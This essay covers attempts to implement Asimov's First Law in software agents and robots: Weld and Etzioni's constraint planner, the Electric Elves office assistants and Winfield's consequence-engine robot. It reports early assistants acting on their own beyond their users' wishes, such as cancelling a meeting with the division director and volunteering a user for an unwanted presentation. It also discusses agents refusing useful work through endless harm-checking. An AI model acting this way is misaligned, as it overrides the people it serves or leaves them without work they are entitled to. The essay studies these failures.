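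Suppose the agent considers deleting the file paper.tex to free disk space. The deletion has the effect ¬isa(paper.tex, file), meaning the file no longer exists. The test returns the condition ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex), so the deletion breaks the constraint if the file has no tape copy. The planner must then use one of four repairs.

| Repair | What the planner does | Can it save the deletion? | Cost of the repair |
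|---|---|---|---|
| Disavow | Adds the action anyway, because its effect was already true at the start | No, the file existed at the start | Proportional to the size of the initial state |
| Confront | Prevents a conditional effect by keeping its trigger false | No, deleting has no trigger to block | Proportional to the size of the trigger |
| Evade | Makes sure the circumstances of a violation will not hold after the action | Yes, by copying the file to tape first | The time needed to work out what must be true beforehand |
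| Refuse | Drops the action and looks for another | No, the agent must free space some other way | Constant |

Confrontation would work if, for example, the delete command erased files only when the computer's trash folder was switched off. The planner would then add the subgoal of having the folder on when the command runs. If the agent rejects an action, it looks for other ways to free the space and refuses the user's request only when it finds none.

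Checking an action against the constraints is fast. The time it takes is proportional to *e* × *c*, where *e* is the number of facts in the action's effects and *c* is the number of elementary conditions in the constraints. For example, checking an action with three effects against constraints that contain 20 conditions takes around 60 comparisons.

The effect on the whole search is harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves the planner with fewer options to explore, which may speed it up, but it may also have to search much deeper for a safe plan, or search forever. If the planner has not yet selected the object an action will affect, the test may reject harmless actions. The resulting plans are still safe, but the planner may miss one that would have worked.

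The planner handles restore constraints in a separate pass, after it has found a safe plan for the user's goal. It adds a clean-up goal for each condition the plan would leave broken. Cleaning can make a new mess, as when crumbs from a countertop fall on the floor, so the planner tests the clean-up actions too. If it can't achieve a clean-up goal, it abandons it and moves on to the next.

This method can fail because the first pass ignores tidiness. It may pick an action that leaves a permanent mess when a clean alternative was available, and the second pass won't change that choice. Weld and Etzioni report that this didn't happen in the cases they investigated. An agent searching old mail, for instance, can easily recompress the files afterwards. They point out that most actions on a computer or in a kitchen are reversible, but using eggs in an omelette is not. For such resources they suggest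 a further constraint, to use as little as possible, but the agent might then have to examine every plan to find the one that uses the least.

### Why the constraints never conflict

Dont-disturb constraints can't contradict each other, however many a user writes, whereas two duties to rescue were enough to produce a contradiction in standard deontic logic. This guaranteed consistency is an advantage because no algorithm can decide in every case whether a set of ordinary constraints, which require a condition to hold over some period, is consistent.

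The constraints must be consistent because all the conditions that are true at the start are true together, and a plan that changes nothing keeps them true. Conditions that are false at the start are not constrained. A user can even write both dont-disturb(*P*(*x*)) and dont-disturb(¬*P*(*x*)), and the agent will leave every instance of *P* as it found it. Weld and Etzioni write this example as a single constraint on *P*(*x*) ∧ ¬*P*(*x*), but under their definition that constraint has no effect, since a contradiction is never true at the start.

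In a world where only the agent causes change, an agent that does nothing satisfies every dont-disturb constraint. Its only reason to act is the user's goal, which has lower priority than the constraints. This is acceptable for an agent that manages disk space, because if it refuses an order, the disk stays full. But the constraints implement only the First Law's prohibition on causing harm, and a robot could obey them by standing still while somebody drowned. This problem is easy to miss because, if only the robot causes change, nobody can come to new harm while it stands by.

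The constraints also do not cover harm that is already under way. If a person is in the water when the robot receives its order, the condition "this person is out of danger" is false in *W*₀, so the robot has no duty to make it true. The robot could even pull the person out and then push them back in. The disavow repair would allow the push because the constraint protects only conditions that were true at the start. A designer could prevent this by comparing each state with the one before it instead of with the initial state, but the agent could then no longer delete its own temporary files, because each file would be protected as soon as it existed.

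The model does not include harm caused by others, such as a colleague deleting the documents or a child walking towards a hole. If a designer added such events and kept the definition, a robot that waited while the child fell would violate the constraint, because the definition requires a condition to hold regardless of who made it false. This would in effect restore the inaction clause.

But it also means the constraints are no longer guaranteed to be consistent, because the world can change even when the robot does nothing. If two children are walking towards two holes and the robot can stop only one of them, no plan satisfies both constraints. The constraints were always compatible before only because the model left out situations in which a robot has to rescue someone.

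### Vigilance

Weld and Etzioni knew that they had left out the half of the First Law that forbids allowing harm through inaction. They call an agent vigilant if it prevents a human from harming herself, and they see a primitive form of vigilance in the prompt to confirm that you want to delete all your files. They suggest that each constraint could be labeled with the agents it applies to. A constraint marked "self" would work as before. One marked "Sam" would make the agent try to stop Sam from violating the constraint, or clean up after him, and one marked "everyone" would do the same for all other agents.

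They give three reasons for doubting their own suggestion. The agent doesn't know what other people are trying to do, so it might undo something they want, or tidy the kitchen while the cook is still using it. They also expect users to find vigilance extremely annoying. Finally, an agent that can't see everything might turn down useful work and spend all its time checking for dangers it might be able to prevent.

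The endless checking is the most serious problem because it follows from the ranking of the laws. Preventing harm outranks obedience, and there is always somewhere the agent hasn't checked. Clarke worried that slight risks to humans would keep a robot from ever reaching the Second Law. An agent with incomplete information might never reach it even if there were no risks, because it would have to keep checking for them. To avoid this, a designer has to decide how much checking is enough, which the First Law doesn't specify.

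### Forbidden and required behaviour in an office assistant

The most direct reply to Weld and Etzioni was *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (2002), by David Pynadath and Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California. Their approach allowed for actions with uncertain results and let users require behaviour as well as forbid it. They tested it in Electric Elves, which gave members of their research group software assistants named Friday. Each assistant could reschedule its user's meetings, volunteer the user for presentations and order lunch.

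An early version of the Friday assistant learned from its user's past choices when to act and when to ask. Both waiting and acting did damage, though nobody was injured. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) reports that once a Friday had asked a question, it would wait indefinitely for the answer while the other people sat in the meeting room. The developers added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant acted by itself, and this led to worse failures. One Friday cancelled Tambe's meeting with the division director, another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, and a third delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. Tambe's assistant also volunteered him for a presentation he was unwilling to give.

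The developers replaced the learned rules with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of decisions with uncertain results. The model lists the possible states, the actions available in each and the probability of each result, and it assigns rewards and penalties. The standard way to find the best policy, which specifies an action for each state, is value iteration. This method repeatedly recalculates the value of each state from the values of the states that could follow it. For a single meeting, the model had about 2,800 states, which recorded details such as the time, the user's location and whether the user had answered. The assistant could wait, ask the user, delay or cancel the meeting, or announce whether the user would attend.

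Users could add four types of constraint:

- **Forbidden state:** the probability of ever reaching the state must be 0.
- **Forbidden action:** the probability of ever taking the action in a given state must be 0.
- **Required state:** the agent must reach the state with probability 1.
- **Required action:** the agent must reach a given state and take the action there with probability 1.

Some users forbade their assistants from moving meetings to lunchtime. Others specified situations in which the assistant could only ask, so it had to leave the decision to them. If the constraints rule out every action in some state, they also rule out the state itself and any earlier action that might lead to it.

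To enforce the constraints, the algorithm gives each state three values instead of one. *F* records whether there is any chance of breaking a prohibition, *N* is the set of requirements that the agent is certain to meet, and *U* is the expected reward. The algorithm prefers a policy that cannot break a prohibition to one that might. If two policies are tied, it prefers the one that is certain to meet every requirement the other is certain to meet and at least one more. It compares rewards last. The exceptions in Asimov's laws set the same kind of strict priority.

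Scerri and colleagues prove that an agent following the resulting policy has zero probability of breaking a prohibition exactly when *F* is false. The agent is certain to meet every requirement exactly when *N* contains them all. The algorithm counts a requirement as unmet if the agent would almost surely meet it eventually but with no limit on how long that might take. This would be sensible for a rescue too. The proof's value depends on how accurately the world is described, as it would for the proofs that Bringsjord and colleagues wanted.

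A guarantee of zero probability is realistic for a prohibition on lunchtime meetings, because the assistant controls whether it moves a meeting to lunchtime. It works less well for physical harm. The algorithm treats a one-in-a-million chance of breaking a prohibition the same as a certainty. If every available action carries some risk, *F* is true for all of them, and the algorithm chooses by requirements and reward, even if another action would be much safer.

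Required states come closer to the inaction clause than anything in Weld and Etzioni's planner. A designer could require the state "the person is out of danger", and doing nothing would no longer be enough. But if a requirement conflicts with a prohibition, the algorithm keeps the prohibition, so in the earlier collision case the robot would let the person fall. Scerri and colleagues say that a designer can reverse this ranking, and that the agent can warn its user about the conflict in either case. Neither ranking helps when the robot can save only one of two people, because neither policy's set of satisfied requirements contains the other's.

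Ten people in the research group used the assistants heavily between June and December 2000, and in that time the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half their meetings delayed or cancelled, and the assistants usually made at least half of these changes without a human decision. After the switch to the decision process, none of the four earlier failures happened again. The remaining errors were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early.

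Scerri and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the rewards and costs. For instance, the high cost of a wrong cancellation led an assistant to ask before cancelling. They did not compare the mistakes of assistants with and without user constraints, so these results don't show that the constraints made the assistants safer. They did measure how the constraints affected computation, using ten constraints collected from all the users. These removed 1,180 of the 2,760 states in the version they tested, and the time needed to find a policy fell by 28%. In an enlarged version with 4,400 states, the time fell by 53%. Constraints can therefore make planning faster, although Weld and Etzioni were right that this depends on the problem.

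The assistants also had effects that no constraint covered. They posted their users' locations on a web page, and users felt they had lost some privacy. Some users started arriving at meetings a minute or two early, in case their assistant decided they were late and delayed the meeting for everyone.

Users struggle to anticipate such effects and forbid them in advance. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh have the agent ask about them. The agent first looks for a policy whose side effects it already knows to be safe. If there isn't one, it asks the user about other side effects, using as few questions as possible, until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. This protects people from harms they forgot to list, as long as the model includes those harms. But the method depends on users answering, and the early Fridays failed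 partly because their users often didn't respond.

### Orders and uncertainty in teams

Tambe later returned to the laws with different colleagues. *Asimovian Multiagents* (Schurr, Varakantham and colleagues, 2007) applied the First and Second Laws to teams of people and software agents, to get guarantees about the teams' behavior. The researchers found three difficulties. Asimov had written the laws for one robot dealing with one human, so they had to adapt the laws to teams. They also had to replace the abstract word "harm" with something concrete that a program could check. And neither the people nor the agents had perfect information.

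They tried the laws in two domains and had to make them concrete differently in each. Their main conclusion is that an agent must detect when it lacks information and resolve the uncertainty while still obeying the laws. This is difficult in a team because other people may be depending on the agent while it finds out. For example, an early version of Friday waited for its user's answer to avoid making a mistake, which wasted everyone else's time.

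Uncertainty also affects the Second Law, because a robot has to know what an order would lead to before it can apply the exception for harmful orders. Weld and Etzioni's planner can work this out because it has complete information. In a disaster, the person giving orders may see the whole situation but not the conditions around each agent. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008) report in *RIAACT* that human advice sometimes made a team perform worse in simulated disaster response, and that agents can't blindly accept or reject it. Under Asimov's laws, a robot can't refuse an order merely because it is a poor one. But a poor order in a rescue may lead to deaths, so the robot would have to estimate how much harm obeying would do before it knew whether it had to obey.

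## Predicting harm by simulation

A robot under the inaction clause must continually predict what will happen to a person if it does not intervene. Weld and Etzioni's planner never had to do this, because nothing in its world changed unless the agent changed it. *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes experiments at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in which a small mobile robot used a simulator to make these predictions, with other robots in the arena standing in for people.

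Alan Winfield once thought it impossible to build a machine that chooses its actions by ethical rules. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025), he traces his change of mind to a simple case. If you see someone about to walk into a hole in the pavement, you will probably stop them. That takes good intentions, but you also need to predict where the person is going and what will happen when they get there. Winfield realised that roboticists already had software for such predictions, because they routinely test control programs in a simulator before risking a real robot. To help in a rescue, the simulator would have to be built into the robot and run much faster than real time.

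### The controller, step by step

The robot has an ordinary controller that senses, plans and acts. A second loop runs beside it and repeats these steps:

1. An object tracker finds the position and heading of the robot and of anyone else in the arena. The simulation starts from there.
2. The consequence engine, a simulator that predicts the outcome of each candidate action for the robot and for others, goes through the robot's possible next actions one at a time. It plays each one out with a model of the surroundings, a model of the robot and an exact copy of the robot's own control program.
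3. The action evaluator converts each simulated outcome into danger scores, one for the robot and one for each other party.
4. The safety/ethical logic compares the scores and applies a rule that says whose safety comes first.
5. Action selection, which belongs to the ordinary controller, receives the results and picks the action that the robot carries out.

Action selection receives nothing until the engine has tested every candidate. The loop then starts again from fresh positions and discards its earlier predictions.

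The second loop is an ethical layer, since the robot can drive normally without it. In Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014), Winfield compares it to a governor that rules out actions but never selects one. This comparison understates the engine's influence, because an engine that rules out 29 of a robot's 30 options determines what the robot does.

Dennis and Fisher (2018) point out in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that the purpose of the experiment was to divert the robot from its task for ethical reasons, which a simple veto on its plans could not do. The engine can divert the robot because it tests every move on a fixed list, including moves the task would never call for, such as driving at a pedestrian. The robot can therefore find a protective action only if the list includes one.

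### Four actions and one rule

Winfield and colleagues explain the logic with an example in which a robot and a human are both heading for a hole. The robot can move ahead and to the left, straight ahead, or ahead and to the right, or it can stand still. The action evaluator scores a safe outcome as 0, a low-speed collision as 4 and a fall into the hole as 10.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted outcome |
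|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls |

The published rule has two branches:

- If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, output the actions that are safe for the robot.
- Otherwise, output the action or actions that are least dangerous for the human.

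The human's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10. They differ, so the second branch applies, and "ahead right" has the lowest score. The robot therefore drives into the human, although it could have stood still at no risk to itself.

If the human were walking well clear of the robot and the hole, all four human scores would be 0. The first branch would then apply and rule out only "ahead", which takes the robot into the hole. "Ahead right" would be safe because there would be nobody to collide with. The same branch applies when no action can help the human. Every action then scores 10 for the human, who counts as "equally safe" under all of them, and the robot chooses an action that keeps itself safe.

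Winfield and colleagues thought the rule matched the First Law remarkably well, because the robot avoids collisions with people but will risk one to prevent something worse. In the blog post *Towards an Ethical Robot*, which has the same title as the paper, Winfield (2014) adds that the rule also matches the Third Law, since the robot protects itself when nobody needs rescuing. The rule has no counterpart to the Second Law, because nobody gives this robot orders.

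The table only loosely matches Asimov's text, which flatly forbids a robot to injure a human. It gives a collision caused by the robot a human score of 4, on the same scale as a fall that the robot merely allows. This common scale avoids the contradiction that appeared in deontic logic when a collision was the only means of rescue, but it also means that the designer has settled the conflict by choosing the numbers. If Winfield and colleagues had scored any collision with a human at 10, all four human scores would have been equal, and the robot would have let the person fall. Any value below 10 produces the rescue, since the rule depends only on which score is lowest.

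The example does not show whether the robot puts the human first or just minimises total harm. Winfield noted in 2025 that "ahead right" also has the lowest combined score. The totals are 10, 20, 8 and 10, so a robot that added the two columns would make the same choice. The two methods would lead to different choices if the collision were worse for the robot and scored 7 in its column. The total for "ahead right" would then rise to 11, and a robot minimising the total would let the human fall. A robot following the published rule would still collide, because that rule gives the human strict priority.

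The rule does not implement the full lexicographic ordering that the Three Laws imply, because its second branch ignores the robot's own scores. If two actions protected the human equally well and one of them took the robot into the hole, the rule would output both. Comparing the robot's scores among the tied actions would fix this.

### The arena and the half-second budget

The researchers used e-pucks, small wheeled robots designed for teaching engineering. The A-robot, named after Asimov, carried the consequence engine. The H-robot, which stood in for the human, drove straight ahead and used infrared sensors to steer around nearby obstacles, but it could not detect the hole.

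The hole was a 60 by 60 cm square that existed only in software, in an arena measuring 220 by 180 cm. Winfield's team programmed the A-robot's simulated surroundings in advance, including the hole's position, so the robot could not have responded if somebody had moved the hole. Its knowledge of other robots came from an external motion-capture system that followed reflective markers on each robot's "hat". The A-robot used its own infrared sensors only for avoiding obstacles at short range.

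These arrangements remove most of the perception problem. Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, report almost no measurement noise in a related experiment with the same kind of engine and tracking. They add that a robot would find it much harder to estimate the position and heading of others using a camera, for example.

The e-puck's processor was also too weak to run the simulator, an open-source program called Stage, so the team ran it, the rest of the consequence engine and the action selection on a laptop connected to the robot by WiFi. Winfield argues on Robohub that the simulator is still "logically" inside the robot. That is fair for a proof of principle, but a robot that depended on an external laptop in this way would need a reliable connection.

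The engine produced a new decision every 0.5 seconds. Stage ran at about 600 times real time, so it could simulate about 300 seconds of events in that interval. Each simulation covered the next 10 seconds, so the engine could test about 30 candidate actions per decision.

Each candidate was an instruction to drive to a particular point. The team laid a 6-by-5 grid of points over a square metre around the hole and the robot's goal, because covering the whole arena would have exceeded the budget. Some of the points lay inside the hole. The robot could change its destination twice a second, so it could steer between the points and was not limited to 30 paths.

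In 10 seconds, the A-robot could travel at most 1 metre and the H-robot about 70 cm. Blum and colleagues explain, for their related experiment, that the robot has no time to get out of the way if the look-ahead is too short, and that predictions become inaccurate if it is too long. A robot that simulated far enough into the future would also almost certainly find danger at the end of every action and be unable to act. Weld and Etzioni had a similar worry about an agent that never stops checking for harm.

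The 10-second limit solves this by restricting the inaction clause to harm predicted within that time. If the H-robot is 12 seconds from the hole, the A-robot predicts no harm and carries on with its task. That matters little in a small arena, because the A-robot will have plenty of chances to check again. A robot that needed a minute to reach someone would need a longer forecast, which would be less accurate. Blum and colleagues suggest giving distant dangers less weight instead of ignoring them, but they didn't need to do this themselves because their computer could not simulate much further ahead.

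The A-robot's simulation kept the H-robot's current speed and direction constant, a simplification that would be much more serious with real people. The H-robot did not drive perfectly straight, but the engine reduced the effect of such errors by restarting from the H-robot's true position every half second. As the two robots came together, the predictions covered shorter distances and became more accurate.

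### From the rule to a weighted sum

The researchers could score four actions by hand, but they needed a formula to score 30. They used potential functions, which assign a value to every point on the floor. One function favoured points closer to the A-robot's goal. A stronger one favoured points closer to any robot in danger, and it was zero when the simulation predicted no danger to others. The researchers added the functions, calculated the sum at each grid point and then took account of the danger predicted for each robot.

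Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, describe the result as a weighted sum of four considerations. In symbols, the score of a move *x* is

score(*x*) = *w*₁*G*(*x*) − *w*₂*R*(*x*) − *w*₃*H*(*x*) + *w*₄*N*(*x*)

Here *G* measures how close the move brings the A-robot to its goal. *R* is 1 if the move puts the A-robot in danger and 0 otherwise, and *H* is the same for the H-robot. *N* measures how close the move brings the A-robot to an H-robot in danger. The *w*s are positive weights that the designer chooses. The robot takes the move with the highest score.

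If the weights are badly chosen, enough progress towards the goal can make up for a fall. To give the human strict priority, the designer has to make *w*₃ larger than everything that the other terms could contribute against it. If *G* and *N* run from 0 to 1 and there is one H-robot, the condition is

*w*₃ > *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₄

Suppose that *w*₁ is 1, *w*₂ is 10 and *w*₄ is 2, for a total of 13. With *w*₃ at 20, the worst possible rescue, in which the A-robot falls into the hole and gains nothing else, scores −10. The best possible failure to rescue scores 1 + 2 − 20 = −17, so the robot sacrifices itself. With *w*₃ at 12, below that total, the same failure scores −9, which is higher than the rescue's score. The formula includes no check that would alert a designer to this mistake.

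Dennis and colleagues report that the Bristol team chose weights so that danger to a human would rule out an action, whatever its other advantages. Winfield and colleagues do not give the weights. In the later experiment by Blum and colleagues, where the robot had only itself to protect, a typical penalty for a dangerous move was 100 times the largest value a move could earn for progress.

The pull towards anyone in danger has no equivalent in the if-then rule. Winfield and colleagues say that the pull wasn't strictly necessary but made the A-robot react much faster. This is likely because the rule responds only when one of the 30 simulated moves already ends in a rescue. With the pull, the robot can start moving closer before it has found such a move, and may then find one in a later cycle. When no simulated move ends in a rescue, the rule sends the robot back to its own task, whereas the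 pull keeps drawing it towards the person for as long as the predicted danger lasts.

The A-robot is less likely than Speedy in "Runaround" to get stuck where two forces cancel out, because it compares 30 destinations across the area instead of following the nearest slope. But the sum is harder to read than the rule, whose two branches make it clear that the human comes first. In the working robot, that priority depends on the relative sizes of four numbers. Dennis and colleagues went back to something closer to the original rule for a later version that they could check by formal verification.

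### One robot alone, then a rescue

Trial 1 was a baseline in which the A-robot was alone and only its own safety was at stake. The researchers placed its start and goal so that heading straight for the goal would take it into the hole. The consequence engine penalised moves that ended there, and the robot avoided the hole every time by going round it, passing close to a corner.

For trial 2, the team kept the A-robot's start and goal and added one H-robot heading directly for the hole. In a typical run, the A-robot set off along its path from trial 1. By four seconds, the engine had detected the danger to the H-robot and the A-robot had turned to intercept. The A-robot reached the H-robot at 5.6 seconds, the danger had passed by 9.4 seconds, and the A-robot reached its goal at 14.8 seconds. Its path matched the one from trial 1 at the beginning and the end, which is good evidence that the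 detour was a response to the H-robot.

The A-robot rescued the H-robot in every run, but Winfield and colleagues do not state how many runs there were. The paper refers to "a number of experiments" and Winfield's blog post to "multiple runs". The number matters for judging reliability, because a robot that failed a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding in ten straight runs. Trial 2 shows that the method can work on physical robots in real time, as the researchers intended, but it doesn't establish a failure rate.

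Blum and colleagues measured the effect of prediction more fully, though for a robot protecting only itself. Their robot had to travel along a corridor while five others moved about at random. When it relied on its infrared sensors, another robot was within 22 cm of it for 25% of the time, on average. With a consequence engine, this fell to 2%, but the robot travelled 37% further and took 61% longer. These averages come from 54 runs with each method on real robots.

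In the trial 2 rescues, the A-robot drove into the H-robot's path. The H-robot's infrared sensors detected an obstacle, and its own avoidance program turned it away from the hole. The paths show near collisions, not the collision that the scoring table describes. Winfield said in 2025 that the score of 4 really stood for "simple obstacle avoidance, so no collision at all".

The experiment never tested the hardest choice in the example, which is whether to hurt somebody in order to save them. The A-robot only had to get in the way, and the person it had to save always steered around obstacles and, on this occasion, steered in a useful direction. Somebody absorbed in a phone might trip over the robot, or step around it and carry on towards the hole. In either case, the engine could choose well only if its simulated human behaved in the same way.

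### A "minimally ethical" robot

Winfield and colleagues describe their design as an architecture for a "minimally ethical robot", but say an ethicist need not accept it as ethical. In his blog post, Winfield adds only that even minimally ethical robots could be useful.

The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who had read the paper, went a little further. Winfield quotes her in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015) as saying that the robot could be called ethical in a limited way. She argued that most moral philosophers think an action's consequences matter at least somewhat, and this robot can take them into account. It can therefore attend to one kind of moral consideration, which is a much weaker claim than saying it can choose the right action all things considered.

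Winfield classed the robot as an "explicit ethical agent", the philosopher James Moor's term for a machine that can reason about ethics. He reasoned that it predicts the consequences of its actions, evaluates them and applies a rule. He also called it an ethical zombie, because it has to follow its harm-minimising rules and can't justify a decision afterwards.

Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, disputes the classification. She argues that the programmer set the robot's preferences and that its behaviour is specific to one situation. She thinks the robot may belong in Moor's lower category of implicit ethical agents, machines with good behaviour built in. Moor's example is a cash machine that pays out the right amount. More generally, she objects that researchers use "ethical" for robot behaviour that often has more to do with safety.

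Sharkey seems to have the stronger argument. If the team had relabelled the H-robot as a runaway shopping trolley, the same program would have rescued it. The robot's respect for human life is a weight that its designers attached to one object in the arena. But her objection is about what to call the robot and doesn't undermine the engineering result. The A-robot left its own task to prevent harm it had not caused, which the dont-disturb constraints could not have made it do.

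Dennis and Fisher point out that simulation suits physical safety but is not effective for identifying risks to a person's free will and autonomy. It may also fail to predict how private information will spread within a family. If a care robot's user wanted to go for a steep walk, the simulation engine could estimate the chance of a fall, but it would have no score for the user's annoyance at being stopped.

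Winfield's team began writing up their results after trial 2, but wanted to report more than a working robot. They added a second H-robot heading for the hole and gave the A-robot no rule for choosing between the two, because they thought ethicists should decide the rule.

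## The robot with two people to rescue

In trial 3, Winfield and colleagues placed two H-robots at the same distance from the hole and pointed both at it. The A-robot had the same starting place, goal and program as in trial 2, where it had rescued a single H-robot every time. The "people" were again small e-puck robots and the hole was virtual, so an H-robot that was not rescued drove over ordinary floor.

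The team ran the trial 33 times.

| H-robots rescued | Runs | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 42% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Both | 3 | 9% |

The A-robot never fell into the hole itself, as Dennis and colleagues note, but it saved only 22 of the 66 H-robots. If it had picked one H-robot in each run and rescued it as reliably as in trial 2, it would have saved at least 33.

The 42% failure rate is specific to this experiment's starting positions, which the team chose so that the A-robot would detect both dangers at about the same time. A less even arrangement would presumably have caused fewer failures. The figure is also a rough estimate because it comes from only 33 runs, and its 95% confidence interval is about 27% to 59%.

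### Why it saved neither

The paper includes snapshots of one failed run. At 5.7 seconds the A-robot had detected danger to both H-robots, and by 10.5 seconds it had missed its chance to reach either. It then turned back towards its own goal and arrived at 21.2 seconds. At full speed, the A-robot could have driven 48 cm in the 4.8 seconds between detecting the danger and missing its chance. In the typical run from trial 2, it reached the H-robot only 1.6 seconds after turning to intercept it.

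The consequence engine made nine or ten decisions in those 4.8 seconds, and the controller kept no record of its previous choice. Saving either H-robot, H or H2, meant losing the other, so the two rescues scored equally or nearly so.

The A-robot's score gave little credit for having already travelled part of the way to H, which would give a person a reason to carry on. The pull towards a robot in danger depended on where a destination lay, so a point beside H had the same pull whether the A-robot was near or far. The A-robot's own position mattered only in the simulation, which predicted whether it would arrive in time. As long as it could still reach either H-robot, getting closer to one did not settle the choice.

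Starting afresh every half second had been useful in trial 2 because it corrected prediction errors. With two targets, it also let the A-robot abandon a rescue it had already begun.

Winfield and his colleagues described the failure in two ways. According to the paper, the engine favoured neither H-robot, so the A-robot tried to rescue both at the same time, which suggests that it headed somewhere between them. Winfield's blog post, written after the team had studied the videos, describes a robot that starts towards one H-robot, almost immediately notices the other and "changes its mind", which suggests that it alternated between two targets.

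Adding the pulls of two endangered robots can produce either fault, depending on how the pull weakens with distance. Suppose H and H2 are 60 cm apart and each exerts a pull that depends on the distance *d* in centimetres.

| Pull of each H-robot | Total beside H | Total halfway | Total beside H2 | Best destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −*d* | −60 | −60 | −60 | Anywhere on the line between them |
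| −*d*² | −3,600 | −1,800 | −3,600 | Halfway |
| 10/(10 + *d*) | 1.14 | 0.50 | 1.14 | Beside either one |

With the second formula, the robot drives between the two H-robots and may reach neither. With the third, it has two equally good targets, and a tiny change in the measurements can make it switch between them. Winfield and colleagues do not give the formula for the rescue pull, but they describe the pull of the A-robot's own goal as proportional to distance, like the first formula. If the rescue pull had the same form, every point on the line between the H-robots would be equally good, and the weak pull of the A-robot's own goal would decide where on that line it went.

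The blog's account is probably closer to what happened, because it is based on the recordings. Also, once the simulation finds a move that saves somebody, that move should score better than a compromise, because the engine penalises predicted falls and heading for the halfway point leads to two. But both descriptions could fit the same run. A robot that changes target every half second drives at most 5 cm before it turns, so its overall path runs up the middle.

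Making the robot remember its target would stop it from alternating between the two people. It could still choose a point halfway between them, though, and if it sticks to that point it will miss them both. To prevent that, the designer has to score each rescue separately, so that being fairly near two people at once doesn't raise a destination's score.

### How noise produced the rescues

Winfield and colleagues were surprised that the A-robot saved at least one H-robot in 58% of runs, and they attributed this to noise. The robots never started in exactly the same places or at the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one H-robot first. Because the engine ran only twice a second, the A-robot then briefly had a single target.

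Very small differences are enough for this. An H-robot moved about 7 cm per second, or 3.5 cm between decisions. If H started 1 cm closer to the hole than H2, it would come within the engine's 10-second forecast about 0.14 seconds earlier. The engine checks every half second, so there is about a 29% chance that a check would fall in that gap and detect H alone. With a lead of 3.5 cm or more, the engine would always detect H first.

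Detecting one H-robot before the other gave the A-robot a head start but did not guarantee a rescue. The dithering that Winfield saw in the videos began the same way. The head start presumably had to last until the A-robot had turned the first H-robot away, or at least until the second was no longer an equally good target.

After a successful first rescue, only one H-robot was in danger, so the A-robot faced the same situation as in trial 2. In three runs it had just enough time to reach the second H-robot too, helped by small differences between the H-robots' paths. In a typical run with one rescue, it turned briefly towards the other H-robot and then gave up.

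So the 19 successful runs are not evidence that the program could resolve a dilemma. Lasting differences, such as a starting position slightly closer to one person, sometimes determined which way the robot went. Noise could also hinder a rescue, because an error that changes between measurements can reverse a near-tie and send the robot the other way.

Indecision also does less harm when there is time to spare. In *Could we make a moral machine?*, Winfield (2016) presented a clip from a later experiment that Dieter Vanderelst designed and coded. In the clip, an indecisive robot still saved both of the others, though a single clip doesn't establish how often this happens.

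### "Paralysed by choice"

Within weeks, Rutkin (2014), in *Ethical trap*, reported the result for New Scientist under a headline about a robot "paralysed by choice of who to save". The article gave the correct number of failures and explained that the humans were other machines, but it also said that in the 14 failed runs the robot had wasted time "fretting over its decision". *A Major Flaw* (2014), a blog post relaying a digest of the story, likewise attributed the failures to the time the robot spent deciding.

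The robot failed because its engine made each new decision before the robot had carried out the last one. Slow deliberation was not the cause, since the engine produced a decision every half second, as it had in trial 2. The robot was not paralysed either. The snapshots of the failed run show it moving throughout, and it finished its errand afterwards. A faster computer would not obviously have helped, since it would have given the robot more opportunities to change course.

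Rutkin also wrote that the robot "sometimes" saved one human proxy, although saving one was the most common result. Her description of the robot pushing a proxy out of danger was also inaccurate, because the A-robot moved into the H-robot's path and the H-robot's own program steered it away.

The robot's designers had deliberately given it no rule for choosing between two people in equal danger. Giant Freakin Robot's *Asimov’s First Law In Action* misleadingly said in its headline that the robot "Can't Figure Out How To Do The Right Thing", which suggests that it was looking for a moral answer and failed to find one.

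Some of this language came from the researchers. The paper's captions describe a robot that "cannot decide", and Winfield wrote of "really great dithering". When a reader objected that the robot had no mind to make up, Winfield replied that he had used "a bit too much anthropomorphic licence" but maintained, accurately, that the robot does change its decision.

### What Asimov had already written

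The First Law gives the robot the same duty to each person, which produced a contradiction in standard deontic logic. Clarke had foreseen the practical problem in 1993. He wrote that a single law could deadlock a robot if two humans were in equal danger and the robot could not protect one without sacrificing the other.

He compared Speedy in "Runaround" to Buridan's ass, the legendary donkey that starves between two equal piles of hay. The comparison fits trial 3 better, because the A-robot is drawn to two destinations and lacks the time to reach both, while Speedy is both drawn to and repelled by a single one.

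Speedy's balance is also much more stable. Small disturbances die out, whereas in trial 3 they often led to a rescue. In Asimov's *Runaround* (1942), Powell concludes that "We've got to get outside both rules", and he does so by invoking the First Law. The A-robot has no such way out, because both demands on it come from the First Law, which has no law above it.

Asimov described a remedy in a later novel, *The Robots of Dawn* (1983), 31 years before the Bristol experiment. When a robot in the novel's account judges two courses of action to be "precisely equal misery-producers", it picks one "in a completely unpredictable way and then follows that unquestioningly", so it does not freeze. Clarke had already quoted the passage when a reader pointed to it in the comments on Winfield's blog post.

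Even in that novel, Asimov's robots can deadlock. Clarke quotes another passage from it in which two roughly equal and contradictory orders trouble a robot. The random choice applies when the alternatives are precisely equal, but on a physical robot the measured positions of H and H2 always differ a little, so their scores will too. A program that chose at random only for exact ties would almost never do so, and the robot would keep trying to rescue whichever person had the higher score at the moment.

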